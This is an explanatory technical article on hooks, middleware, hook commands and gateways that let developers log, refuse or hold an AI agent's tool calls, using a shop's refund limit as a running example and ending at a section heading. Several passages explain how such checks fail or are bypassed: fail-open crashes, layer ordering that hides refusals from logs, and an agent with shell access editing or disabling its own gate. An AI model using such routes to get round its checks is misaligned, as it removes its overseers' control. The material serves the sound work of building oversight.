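# Framework-level hooks for observing and vetoing model tool calls

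## How a tool call travels from the model to an effect

A language model produces text, so it depends on ordinary software to look up an order or send an email. A developer describes a set of tools to the model, and the model's output may then contain a tool call, which is a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. The framework is the program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. People usually call the model and the framework together an agent.

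Many tool calls only read something. Others have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent that the tool cannot undo by itself, such as a sent email or a captured payment. A hook is code that the framework runs at a fixed point around a tool call, to record the call or to stop it before the effect. Hooks range from listeners that are only notified of a call to separate programs whose decisions the framework follows. What any hook can do depends on where it runs in the call's path.

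Suppose a customer-support agent for an online shop has four tools. `look_up_order` reads the order database, `send_email` writes to the customer, `issue_refund` pays money back through the shop's payment provider, and `run_shell` runs any command on the machine that hosts the agent. The shop always requires a person to approve refunds above 100 dollars. The case is plausible, since OpenAI's *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a developer might let a model do.

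### The loop, and one refund going through it

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The framework does the running, in a loop:

1. It sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.
2. The model's reply contains either a final answer or one or more tool calls. Anthropic's interface marks a reply that contains calls for the application with the stop reason `tool_use`.
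3. The framework parses each call and checks the arguments against the schema. Its dispatcher, the part that matches a tool call to code, then runs the tool.
4. The framework adds each output to the conversation, labelled with the identifier of the call it answers.
5. It sends the longer conversation back to the model, and repeats until a reply arrives with some other stop reason.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source agent framework, traces this loop to ReAct, a 2023 design in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. Early versions described the tools in prose inside the prompt and relied on the model to format its requests correctly. Typed schemas replaced that approach, which helps hooks because a program can now compare a field called `amount_usd` with 100 instead of having to interpret a sentence.

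Suppose a customer writes that a 240-dollar coffee machine arrived broken. The model emits a `look_up_order` call, the framework returns the order, and the next reply contains this block, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_07",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 }
}
```

So far no money has moved. The block is data in the framework's memory, and a program could still discard it. In OpenAI's format, the arguments arrive as a JSON string inside the call, so the framework must decode them before any rule can compare 240 with 100.

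Validation comes next, but a call can pass it and still break the shop's rule, as the one above does. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which the arguments reliably follow the schema, and recommends always enabling it. A schema can require `amount_usd` to be a number. It could also cap the number at 100, but that would rule out larger refunds altogether, and the shop wants to pay those once a supervisor agrees.

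The dispatcher can be as small as OpenAI's sample, a single `case` statement with one branch for each tool and a last branch that raises an error for an unknown name. Here the branch for `issue_refund` calls a function, the function sends a request to the payment provider with the shop's credentials, and the provider pays the customer, which is the effect. After that, the framework wraps the function's output in a `tool_result` block with the identifier `toolu_07` and calls the model again to write a reply to the customer. No step on this path applied the 100-dollar rule. The developer may have written the rule into the prompt, but then the shop relies on the model to follow it every time.

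### Where a check can sit and what it can do

An interception point is any point between a tool call and its effect where a check can run. Right after the model produces its output, the framework has the whole turn, including every call and any surrounding text. Code that runs at this point can enforce rules about combinations of calls, such as not sending an email about a refund in the same turn as the refund itself.

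Just before dispatch, code receives one call with its name and decoded arguments. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) places its gate for agents' actions here, after the agent has settled on an action and before it has taken it. This is the natural place for the shop's rule if the arguments contain what the rule needs, but they may not. OpenAI advises developers to leave out arguments that the application already knows, and gives the example of a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters. A check before dispatch would then receive no arguments. Code inside the tool has the order and can work out the amount. It also runs whenever other parts of the shop's software call the same function, with or without a model.

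Further along, a check can sit on the network between the framework and the payment provider. It reads the request that leaves the machine, whichever code sent it, but it usually has no access to the conversation that led to the request. Finally, code can run after the tool returns its output and before the model's next turn. It can strip a card number from an order record so that the model never receives it, but it can't prevent a refund that the tool has already issued.

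A check that runs before the effect can allow the call, which then proceeds unchanged. It can also refuse the call, in which case the tool does not run and the framework gives the model a refusal result, a message saying that the call did not go through, instead of the tool's output. It can also rewrite the call, for example by lowering an amount from 240 dollars to 100, and let the new version proceed. The conversation still contains the original arguments after a rewrite, so unless the result mentions the change, the model's next message may promise the customer 240 dollars.

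The last verdict is to hold the call until somebody decides whether to allow or refuse it. The shop's rule requires this verdict, which is the hardest for a framework to support because the call and the conversation must stay intact while the supervisor is away. Zhu and colleagues argue that such checkpoints belong in the runtime itself. They say most open-source systems leave permissions to each application's configuration or to wrappers around single tools, and that this fails when nobody can predict which path an agent's work will take. Their framework requires explicit authorization before high-risk operations. The argument is plausible for an agent with `run_shell`, but weaker for one with three narrow tools, where a developer can list every path in advance.

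Unlike a hook that can veto a call, an observer copies the call into a log and returns nothing that the framework acts on. It can run at any interception point or after the effect, and it need not delay anything. A log that records every refund therefore doesn't show that anything could have stopped one.

### Parallel calls, sub-agents and MCP

The loop described so far handles one call at a time, but by default Claude may make several in one reply. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the application run them together or one after another. The application must return a result to the model for every call. If it did not run a call, it returns an error result with a short explanation. OpenAI also tells developers to expect zero, one or several calls in a reply, and offers a setting that limits the number to one.

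A hook's verdict on one call therefore leaves open what happens to the other calls from the same turn. If the model requests the 240-dollar refund together with an email announcing it, and the framework holds the refund but lets the email go out, the shop has told a customer something untrue. Anthropic suggests running tools with side effects in sequence, which helps only if the framework also stops the sequence when it holds a call.

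A sub-agent is an additional agent loop that handles part of a task, with its own conversation and often its own tools. In SemaClaw, a model draws up a graph of subtasks, and an ordinary scheduler then assigns them to different agents. Each agent emits its own tool calls, and a hook on the main agent's loop covers them only if the framework also applies the hook to that agent's loop.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets tools run in separate programs called servers. The framework is the client and exchanges messages with the servers in JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard format for remote function calls. A `tools/list` request returns the available tools and their schemas, and a `tools/call` request calls one by name with arguments. If the shop moved `issue_refund` to an MCP server, the model would emit much the same call as before, but the dispatcher would send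 a `tools/call` message, and the code that pays the customer would run in another process, perhaps on another company's machine.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions and the opening handshake, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. A gateway, a separate service that checks each request between the framework and its tool servers, can therefore interpret a request without having received the earlier ones. Enforcing a rule that spans several calls, such as a daily limit on refunds per customer, still requires storing data from earlier calls separately. In an example request from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, HTTP headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can identify refund calls without parsing the body. A server can also specify arguments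 to be copied into headers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) permits this for strings, integers and booleans but not for the decimal `number` type, so a refund amount would have to be given in whole cents to be copied.

The same specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that clients show the arguments to the user before contacting the server. It does require clients to treat annotations, the properties with which a server describes how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A hook that allows a call because the tool's own server labels the tool harmless is relying on the server it was meant to check.

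A server can pause a call too. It returns a request for more input, and the client resends the call with that input and a new request identifier. A single refund may therefore appear as two requests in a gateway's log.

### The standard for judging a check

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of mechanism since 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how users with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed that some user was hostile and could write programs. Its answer was the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement this concept the reference validation mechanism. It must be tamper proof,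 must always be invoked, and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

The reasons apply to hooks almost unchanged. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts can't be trusted. If the system suspends the mechanism for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small enough to analyze. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) applied this to the operating system as well, since on most machines of the day it ran with its memory checks off. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in all cases. Anderson did not accept failed attempts to break in as a substitute for this analysis, because they left the state of the system's security unknown.

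The study applied the conditions to a real machine, a Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze. The same reasoning applies to a hook. A refund check may be only twenty lines long, but the mechanism to be analyzed also includes the framework code that decides whether to call it.

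Anderson was more hopeful about query systems, whose users could only query a database, and judged that even an existing machine could support a secure one. The remaining risk was that somebody had hidden a trap door in the software. An agent with `look_up_order`, `send_email` and `issue_refund` resembles a query system. Adding `run_shell` makes it a general programming system, because a shell command can contact the payment provider directly or edit the file that installs the hook.

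*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, states the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For tool calls, this means that every action must pass the check before it takes effect. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from, which for the shop means knowing which customer's conversation produced a refund. The tutorial also advises skepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks. If a supervisor approves a 140-dollar refund and the framework stores "`issue_refund`: approved", the next refund, for 2,000 dollars, goes through on the earlier approval.

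A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access on permission, so anything not explicitly allowed is forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon complain about, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which normal use may never reveal. The same reasoning favours a fail-closed check, which refuses the call when the check itself crashes or gives no answer, over a fail-open one, which lets the call proceed. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

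Few builders of hooks have publicly assessed their work against Anderson's conditions. Taneja and Weber did, and their gate meets the conditions unevenly. They claim only partial tamper resistance, because the gate runs as a hook on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with shell access can edit the configuration that installs it. Signed, chained records let an operator detect later changes to the history, but they do not stop the agent from switching the gate off. For the condition about analysis, they offer only a matcher that works on the surface form of commands. Constant invocation seems to be the only condition they count as fully met, which is hard to reconcile with their admission that an agent could reach a tool by a path the hook does not cover.

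## Choosing a form of interception

A developer can check tool calls with a listener, middleware, a wrapped tool, a hook command or a gateway. These five forms differ in what the check receives, which verdicts it can return and who has to change something before it works. To compare them, suppose the shop starts with a simpler rule than it really wants, which is to refuse any refund above 100 dollars and have the customer phone a supervisor. Each form can express that rule in a few lines.

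### Listeners

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps on Apple devices run language models with tools. A developer bundles instructions, tools and model settings into a profile, and can attach callbacks that run at set moments in a session. Apple's *Composing dynamic sessions with instructions and profiles* lists six such moments, and two of them concern tools. `onToolCall` runs after the model has requested a tool and before the framework invokes it, while `onToolOutput` runs once the tool has produced its output. For the shop, this might look as follows:

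```swift
Profile {
    Instructions("You help customers with their orders.")
    LookUpOrder()
    IssueRefund()
}
.onToolCall { call in
    if refundPolicy.exceedsLimit(call) {
        throw RefundError.aboveLimit(call.toolName)
    }
}
.onToolOutput { call, output in
    refundLog.append(call, output)
}
```

The `onToolCall` callback receives the call and returns nothing, so it can't lower the amount or give the model a refusal result; it can only throw an error. Apple recommends this use, and its example throws when an access policy does not permit the call. The error reaches the app code that started the request, so it ends the whole request, not just the refund. That is reasonable when a forbidden call means something has gone badly wrong, but too drastic when a customer has only asked for a refund that is too large.

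Callbacks also combine differently from other settings. If an outer profile and a profile nested inside it both set a temperature, the inner value overrides the outer one. If both register an `onToolCall` callback, the framework runs both. A team can therefore attach the refund check to the outermost profile, and a colleague who later nests a profile for returns can't accidentally replace it. Apple's guide doesn't specify which callback runs first, so neither should depend on the other having run.

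Many listeners can't block the actions they observe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a `FileChanged` event that runs a developer's code after a file has changed, so the code can't prevent the change. This limit is less obvious in the Claude Agent SDK, a library that gives other programs the same agent loop. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a callback there can return an asynchronous output, which lets the agent continue without waiting for the callback's work to finish. The callback can then no longer block or modify the call, so a slow check made asynchronous to save time can only log it.

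### Middleware

Middleware receives the call together with a function that continues it. LangChain, a widely used Python framework, has a method for this called `wrap_tool_call`, which takes two arguments. LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* defines `request` as an object that holds the call, the tool, the agent's current state and the runtime, and `handler` as the function that executes the tool. The refund rule becomes:

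```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refund_limit(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund" and call["args"]["amount_usd"] > 100:
        return ToolMessage(
            content="Refused: a supervisor must handle refunds above $100.",
            tool_call_id=call["id"],
            name=call["name"],
        )
    return handler(request)
```

If the middleware returns a message without calling `handler`, the tool does not run and the model receives the message as a refusal. The middleware can also rewrite the call by passing `handler` a changed request, or edit the output after `handler` returns. Because the state includes the conversation so far, a rule can depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up the order before trying to refund it.

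LangChain's *Custom middleware* also allows a layer to call `handler` several times to retry a failed tool. Each call is independent, and nothing in `handler` itself prevents duplicate actions. If the payment provider issues a refund but its reply gets lost, a retry layer may pay the customer twice.

`wrap_tool_call` runs once for each tool call. For a rule about several calls in one turn, LangChain has the `after_model` hook, which runs after the model replies and before any tool runs, when all the turn's calls are available together.

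Microsoft's Agent Framework takes the same approach, with different signatures in .NET and Python. In .NET, a function middleware receives the agent, a context object, the continuation (`next`) and a cancellation token. Liberty (2026), in *ChatClient Middleware vs. Agent Middleware*, uses it to log each call to a web search tool. In Python, the middleware receives only the context and a continuation named `call_next`. Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* explains that `call_next` takes no arguments because all the layers share one context object and change it directly. The context holds the function, its validated arguments and, after the call, its result. To refuse a refund, a Python layer sets `context.result` and returns without calling `call_next`, or raises `MiddlewareTermination`, which skips the rest of the chain. A third-party guide, codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, describes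 the imports for this as stable in version 1.2.2 of the core package.

The .NET version also has a `Terminate` flag, which stops the framework from sending the tool's result back to the model. Microsoft warns that setting it may also keep other tool calls made alongside that one from running, and may leave a conversation history that later runs can't use. A layer meant to veto a single call, such as one refund, should return a result instead.

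Some frameworks replace the continuation with a pair of hooks. Roman and Roman (2026), in *Orchestral AI*, describe a Python framework with pre-hooks, which run before a tool and can approve, reject or modify the call, and post-hooks, which run afterwards and transform the output. The pre-hooks run in sequence, and the first rejection ends the sequence. Orchestral comes with three of them for security:

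- `DangerousCommandHook` blocks commands that match known patterns, such as `rm -rf`.
- `UserApprovalHook` sorts commands into safe ones, which run, unsafe ones, which it rejects, and a middle group that it shows to the user.
- `SafeguardHook` has a separate language model judge the command.

The built-in post-hooks shorten or summarize long outputs. A pre-hook has no continuation, so it can't retry a tool or catch its errors. But because only the framework runs tools, someone writing a hook can't run a refund twice or forget to continue a harmless call.

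TanStack, which makes open-source web libraries, has an AI middleware function called `onBeforeToolCall` that returns one of four decisions: pass, transform the arguments, skip the tool or abort. Only the first decision returned by any middleware takes effect. This rule is easy to follow, but a middleware that transforms arguments could prevent a later one from checking them.

### The order of nested layers

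With more than one layer of middleware, the order of the layers decides what each of them receives. Suppose the shop adds a layer that writes a log:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def audit(request, handler):
    log("before", request.tool_call)
    result = handler(request)
    log("after", result)
    return result

agent = create_agent(
    model=model,
    tools=tools,
    middleware=[audit, refund_limit],
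)
```

LangChain makes the first layer in the list the outermost one. The `handler` that `audit` receives is therefore `refund_limit` with the tool inside it. A 60-dollar refund takes this path:

1. `audit` writes its "before" line and calls its handler.
2. `refund_limit` compares 60 with 100 and calls its own handler.
3. `issue_refund` pays the customer.
4. `refund_limit` returns the tool's output.
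5. `audit` writes its "after" line and returns the output to the framework.

With a 240-dollar refund, `refund_limit` returns the refusal message in step 2 and the payment never happens. `audit` still writes its "after" line, with the refusal as the result. LangChain has a unit test for this behaviour, which Supermodel Tools reproduces. In the test, an inner layer returns its own result without calling its handler, and the log must show the outer layer's first line, the inner layer's line and the outer layer's last line, in that order.

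Reversing the list to `[refund_limit, audit]` makes `refund_limit` the outer layer. For the 240-dollar refund, it never calls its handler, so neither `audit` nor the tool runs. The log then contains every small refund but none of the refused ones, and a reader would conclude that the agent had never attempted a large refund.

cappylab's *Middleware chain* documents a small project whose MCP server wraps each tool in four layers, which handle every `tools/call` request in a fixed order: telemetry, validation, preconditions and audit. Each layer relies on the ones outside it having already run. Audit is the innermost layer, so a call that fails validation appears in the telemetry but not in the audit record. The project's dispatcher also guards against a layer calling its continuation twice, which LangChain deliberately allows. For tools that make payments, the guard seems the better default.

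A check on an argument has to run after the last layer that can change the argument. Suppose the model may request a refund of 0 dollars to mean "the full price", and a layer called `fill_amount` replaces the 0 with the order's total. If `refund_limit` sits outside `fill_amount`, it compares 0 with its 100-dollar limit and lets a 240-dollar refund through. LangChain advises developers to place critical middleware first in the list, which makes sense for a check that must run whatever the other layers do. In the shop, `audit` therefore belongs outermost and `refund_limit` innermost.

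Microsoft's framework makes this harder to arrange, because a developer can attach middleware to an agent or to a single run, and the agent's layers always wrap the run's. If A1 and A2 belong to the agent and R1 and R2 to the run, execution passes through A1, A2, R1 and R2, reaches the inner work, and returns through R2, R1, A2 and A1. According to the documentation, function middleware follows the same principle. A layer added to one run can therefore rewrite a refund after the agent-wide check has approved it.

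Layers that pause for human approval have their own ordering rules. From version 1.4.6, LangChain's ready-made approval middleware can pause each call separately, inside the tool-call chain. LangChain tells developers to list it before any retry middleware, because otherwise the reviewer is asked again on each retry. When the agent resumes, any layer listed before the approval layer runs again up to the pause. With `audit` outermost, one refund would therefore produce two "before" lines in the log, which is tolerable if the log's readers expect it. A layer that emails the supervisor before calling its handler would likewise send two emails.

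### Wrapped tools

A wrapped tool carries the check in its own code, so the framework can't tell it apart from any other tool. Swift, the language of Apple's framework, makes this convenient with what it calls a protocol, a list of the properties and methods that a type has to provide. The framework accepts any type that conforms to its `Tool` protocol, which mainly requires a description, a type for the arguments and a method named `call(arguments:)`. A type can conform to `Tool` and keep another tool inside it:

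```swift
struct CheckedRefund: Tool {
    let description = "Refund an order"
    let inner = IssueRefund()

    func call(arguments: IssueRefund.Arguments) async throws -> String {
        if arguments.amountUSD > 100 {
            return "Refused: a supervisor must handle refunds above $100."
        }
        return try await inner.call(arguments: arguments)
    }
}
```

Developers may call such a type a protocol wrapper, but the phrase can also describe a gateway, a program that sits in front of a network protocol such as MCP and passes its messages on. The Swift type runs in the app's process, whereas the gateway runs elsewhere and may serve many agents, so it is worth checking which one the writer of a design document means by "protocol wrapper".

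The check in a wrapped tool receives arguments that the framework has already converted to their proper types. It can also look up anything else the tool can reach, so it works even for calls without arguments, such as OpenAI's `submit_refund`. In Apple's framework, a tool can also read the session's history but not change it. A wrapper can give almost the same verdicts as middleware. It can refuse a call by returning an ordinary string, which leaves the conversation intact, or pass changed arguments to `inner`. It can hold a call only by waiting, so if the app quits before the supervisor answers, the pending refund is lost.

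Wrapped tools work without framework support, but whoever registers the tools must give the agent `CheckedRefund` and never the plain `IssueRefund`. This becomes tedious as the number of tools grows. The Go package toolwrap, listed on pkg.go.dev, reduces the work with a function that takes a list of tools and returns wrapped versions, with layers such as auditing and approval already in place. It does not wrap tools added to the list afterwards.

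Some checks belong in the tool because only the tool has the information they need. Orchestral's file-editing tool rejects edits to any file the agent has not read, which prevents the agent from overwriting contents that the model never received. A hook outside the tool could enforce the same rule, but it would need its own record of every file the agent had read.

### Hook commands

A hook command is a separate program that the framework starts before a tool call. Claude Code runs such programs on an event called `PreToolUse`, after the model has produced the arguments and before the tool runs. If the shop's staff used Claude Code with an MCP server named `shop`, the settings file could contain:

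```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "mcp__shop__issue_refund",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "/opt/shop/check_refund.py",
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The matcher selects calls by tool name, and Claude Code builds the names of MCP tools from the server and the tool. The program itself can be short:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
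import json, sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
if event["tool_input"]["amount_usd"] > 100:
    print(json.dumps({"hookSpecificOutput": {
        "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
        "permissionDecision": "deny",
        "permissionDecisionReason":
            "A supervisor must handle refunds above $100.",
    }}))
```

Claude Code writes a JSON object to the program's standard input. According to Anthropic, the object contains the tool's name, its arguments, an identifier for the call and session details. Hooks from settings files also run inside sub-agents, where the object identifies the sub-agent as well. For MCP tools, versions since 2.1.274 add the source of the server's definition, such as the user's settings or a plugin. Anthropic advises basing trust on that source and not on the server's name, which presumably anyone who writes a definition can choose.

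The program writes one of four decisions to its standard output. `allow` lets the call run without a permission prompt, `deny` blocks it, `ask` shows the prompt to the user, and `defer` ends the run so that another program can collect an answer and resume the call later. The program can also replace the call's arguments using the `updatedInput` field. For the shop's full rule, `ask` is of limited use because the prompt goes to whoever is running the session, who may not be a supervisor. If the program prints nothing and exits normally, Claude Code applies its usual permission rules.

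Exit code 2 blocks the call, even if the program has also printed `allow`. Code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, does not block it. If the server later renames the argument to `amount_cents`, the script above crashes when it looks up `amount_usd`, and Python exits with code 1. By default the check then fails open, so the refund continues to the normal permission rules as if no hook existed. A mistyped script path or a timeout (ten minutes by default) has the same result. The `onFailure` line in the settings makes all three cases fail closed, but it requires version 2.1.295 or later. On an older version, the script can catch its own errors and exit with code 2, though that doesn't help if the script never starts.

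The Claude Agent SDK accepts the same decisions from a callback inside the application's own process, which avoids starting a program for each call. A callback that times out blocks the tool call, but a command that times out under default settings lets it proceed. A developer who moves a check from one form to the other should retest its timeout behavior.

Claude Code runs all the matching hooks in parallel, so there are no inner and outer layers, and one hook can't rely on another having run first. If their decisions differ, Claude Code applies the strictest. A hook has to return its decision before it exits. If it leaves the decision to a background process, a `deny` from that process may arrive after Claude Code has stopped reading, in which case the call goes ahead.

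A hook works only if the framework starts the program and enforces its answer, and somebody has to control the settings file. A user can turn off all ordinary hooks with the `disableAllHooks` setting, but hooks that an administrator installs through managed settings keep running even if a user's or project's settings file contains it. This provides some of the tamper resistance that Taneja and Weber could claim only in part for their own gate.

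### Gateways

The framework contacts a gateway as if it were the tool server. The gateway reads each MCP message, answers the ones it refuses and forwards the rest:

```python
def handle(message):
    if message["method"] == "tools/call":
        call = message["params"]
        if (call["name"] == "issue_refund"
                and call["arguments"]["amount_usd"] > 100):
            return {
                "jsonrpc": "2.0",
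                "id": message["id"],
                "result": {"isError": True, "content": [{
                    "type": "text",
                    "text": "Refused: refunds above $100 need a supervisor.",
                }]},
            }
    return forward_to_server(message)
```

The framework receives this reply in place of the tool's output and can pass the text to the model like any other tool error. A gateway can also change a request's arguments before forwarding it, or edit the server's reply. Because it also relays the response to `tools/list`, it can leave `issue_refund` out of the list so that the model never receives a description of the tool. To hold a call, it could return a request for more input, as an MCP server can, if the client supports this.

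The framework keeps the conversation, so the gateway receives sibling calls as unrelated messages. A rule that depends on the customer works only if the request includes a reliable customer identifier. Calls to tools that run inside the framework's process, such as `run_shell`, never reach the gateway.

With a gateway, neither the framework's developers nor the tool's have to change any code. The person who configures the client points it at the gateway's address, and the person who runs the tool server should set it to accept connections only from the gateway. Otherwise, anyone with the server's address and valid credentials can bypass the check.

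A Claude Code hook can be an HTTP endpoint. Claude Code posts the same JSON object to a web address and reads the decision from the response. This resembles a gateway in that a separate service makes the decision, but the tool call itself takes its usual route. If the service is down or returns an error, Claude Code lets the call proceed unless the hook sets `onFailure` to `block`. A gateway that is down can't forward anything, so the refund fails too. A gateway therefore fails closed without any special setting, but an outage also stops the harmless order lookups.

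### How FORGE adds wrappers to existing frameworks

An organization that runs agents on several frameworks would have to write the refund check once for each framework's interface. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that attaches its checks to the frameworks from outside. It uses aspect-oriented programming, a technique from the 1990s. A join point is a place in a program, such as a call to a certain function, where extra code called advice can run. A weaver attaches advice to join points without anyone editing the program.

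FORGE's join points include the functions with which the agent frameworks Langroid, Google's Agent Development Kit and LangChain dispatch tool calls. It wraps each of them, roughly in this way:

```python
original_dispatch = framework.dispatch_tool

def mediated_dispatch(call):
    record_event(call)
    verdict = policy_engine.decide(call)
    if verdict.denied:
        return verdict.explanation
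    return original_dispatch(call)

framework.dispatch_tool = mediated_dispatch
```

The wrapper contains two kinds of advice. One records the call, together with the messages and tool results that led to it, in a graph of events. The other suspends the call until a separate policy engine returns a decision. The engine waits until its copy of the graph includes everything the call depends on, then evaluates the organization's rules. If it denies the call, the tool never runs and the agent receives an explanation. The wrapper doesn't change the list of tools or the agent's loop.

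To place a call in the graph, FORGE has to find the message that caused it, but a dispatch function doesn't always receive that message. Langroid builds an object for each tool call from the model's message, so FORGE tags the object with the message's identifier. For requests from ordinary code, FORGE keeps the identifier in a variable that belongs to the current thread of execution and reads it when the request goes out.

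FORGE also wraps the request functions of httpx and requests, two popular Python libraries for contacting web services. If the shop's `issue_refund` function contacted the payment provider through one of them, FORGE would check the refund first as a tool call and then as a web request. The second check can inspect the exact amount being sent, even if the model's call had no arguments. Code that writes directly to a network socket avoids both checks.

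Palumbo and colleagues also measured how much time the checks add by running FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. With 32 agents running at once in the airline tasks, the median verdict took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the engine and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. The average length of a task changed by less than 7 percent. In a smaller test, where an agent had to summarize files and email the summaries, the average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy. Part of the increase came from agents taking further turns after a refusal, and each such turn takes far longer than the check itself.

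The automatic approach depends on a framework's internal dispatch function, which may move or change its name in any release. A weaver that can no longer find this join point attaches nothing. Hand-written middleware avoids this dependency by using hooks such as LangChain's `wrap_tool_call`, which is documented for outside developers. Palumbo and colleagues say that supporting a new framework requires finding its dispatch boundary and binding the wrapper to it, and updates will presumably sometimes require the same work. The wrapper also runs inside the agent's process, and the paper's proven guarantees exclude policies that let the agent modify that process. An agent with an unrestricted `run_shell` may be able to modify it.

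### Comparing the forms

The entries below describe a check that runs before the tool call takes effect. "Hold" means the form can wait for a person's decision, given any support the table mentions.

| Form | What the check receives | Verdicts | Who has to cooperate | If the check crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | The call | Allow; stop with an error, if the framework permits it | The framework | In Apple's framework, the request ends |
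| Middleware | The call, the agent's state or context, and the continuation | Allow, refuse, rewrite; hold with the framework's pause feature | The framework, and whoever orders the layers | The tool does not run, unless another layer catches the error and continues |
| Wrapped tool | Typed arguments, and whatever the tool can look up | Allow, refuse, rewrite; hold only while the process stays alive | Whoever registers the tools | The tool does not reach its effect |
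| Hook command | A JSON description of one call | Allow, refuse, rewrite, hold | The framework, and whoever controls its settings | In Claude Code, the call proceeds unless `onFailure` is `block` |
| Gateway | One MCP request | Allow, refuse, rewrite; hold if the client supports requests for more input | Whoever configures the client and the server's network access | The request does not reach the server |

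Middleware is usually the place to start for a team that writes its own agent. It can return a proper refusal result, it covers every tool that the framework dispatches, and adding a rule means adding one function to a list. Its weakness is that anyone who can reorder the list can change what a check receives without editing the check, so the order is worth explaining in a code comment and covering with a test.

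A wrapped tool makes more sense when the rule belongs to the tool rather than the agent. The shop's limit arguably does, since a 240-dollar refund costs the shop the same whether a web form or a model triggers it. If so, the best place for the limit is the refund function that both call. A wrapper like `CheckedRefund` covers only the agent, but it is still the obvious choice in a framework with listeners and no middleware, where the alternative is to throw an error and lose the customer's whole request.

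Hook commands suit finished applications like Claude Code, where the user doesn't write the loop. They also let policy owners keep a policy in their own script, in whatever language they prefer, separate from the developers who build the agent. Starting a program for each call takes longer than calling a function, but the delay is small compared with the time a model takes to reply. The default behavior on failure is a bigger concern. Anyone who installs a hook command to enforce a rule should set `onFailure` to `block`, then delete the script once to confirm that the tool call is blocked.

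Gateways are worthwhile when many agents share the same tools, particularly if other teams or companies built those agents. The operator can change a refund limit in one place without releasing a new version of any agent. For a single agent whose tools mostly run in its own process, a gateway adds a service to maintain and intercepts few of its tool calls.

A listener is enough for a log, or for an emergency stop where losing the whole request is acceptable. An approval rule also needs to give the model a refusal it can read and let the conversation continue. Middleware provides both, but with a listener, developers have to build them into the code that catches the error.

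## Refusing a call: how errors pass through the response loop

When a hook refuses a refund call, the tool doesn't run, but the turn isn't finished. The model has no result for its call, and the application has no reply to show the customer. The framework can end the turn with an error, give the model a refusal result and let it continue, or suspend the run until somebody decides on the refund.

### One refund, three routes

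In the earlier example of the 240-dollar coffee machine, the model has emitted its `issue_refund` call with the identifier `toolu_07`, and a hook has compared 240 with 100.

Suppose the hook throws an error that nothing catches. The error travels up through the framework to the line of application code that started the turn. The model receives nothing, because the framework makes no further request to it. The application gets an exception in place of a reply and has to produce the customer's message itself:

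```swift
do {
    let reply = try await session.respond(to: customerMessage)
    show(reply.content)
} catch let error as RefundError {
    show("A supervisor has to approve this refund. Please call us.")
}
```

The customer then reads a fixed sentence that a developer wrote, which at least can't promise money the shop hasn't agreed to pay. But if the customer also asked when a replacement filter would arrive, that question goes unanswered. If the developer forgot the `catch` branch for refunds, the customer probably sees a general error screen and tries again.

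If the framework returns a refusal result instead, it looks like this in Anthropic's format:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_07",
  "is_error": true,
  "content": "Not run: refunds above $100 need a supervisor. No money has moved."
}
```

The model receives this block in the next request and writes a reply that can explain the refusal and answer the question about the filter. The application gets an ordinary reply, so it has no sign of the refusal unless the hook recorded it separately. The model writes the explanation itself, and it could be wrong, for instance by telling the customer that the refund will arrive tomorrow.

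If the framework suspends the run, the call stays pending, the application is notified that a decision is outstanding, and the customer waits. If a supervisor then says no, the framework still has to refuse the call, usually with a refusal result.

Claude Code supports all of this from one hook program. According to Anthropic, the program can return `deny` or `defer`, or print `"continue": false` to stop Claude entirely. The shop could use `deny` for a refund that is too large, but stop the agent if it tries to refund another customer's order, because its next action may be no better.

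### Apple's `onToolCall`

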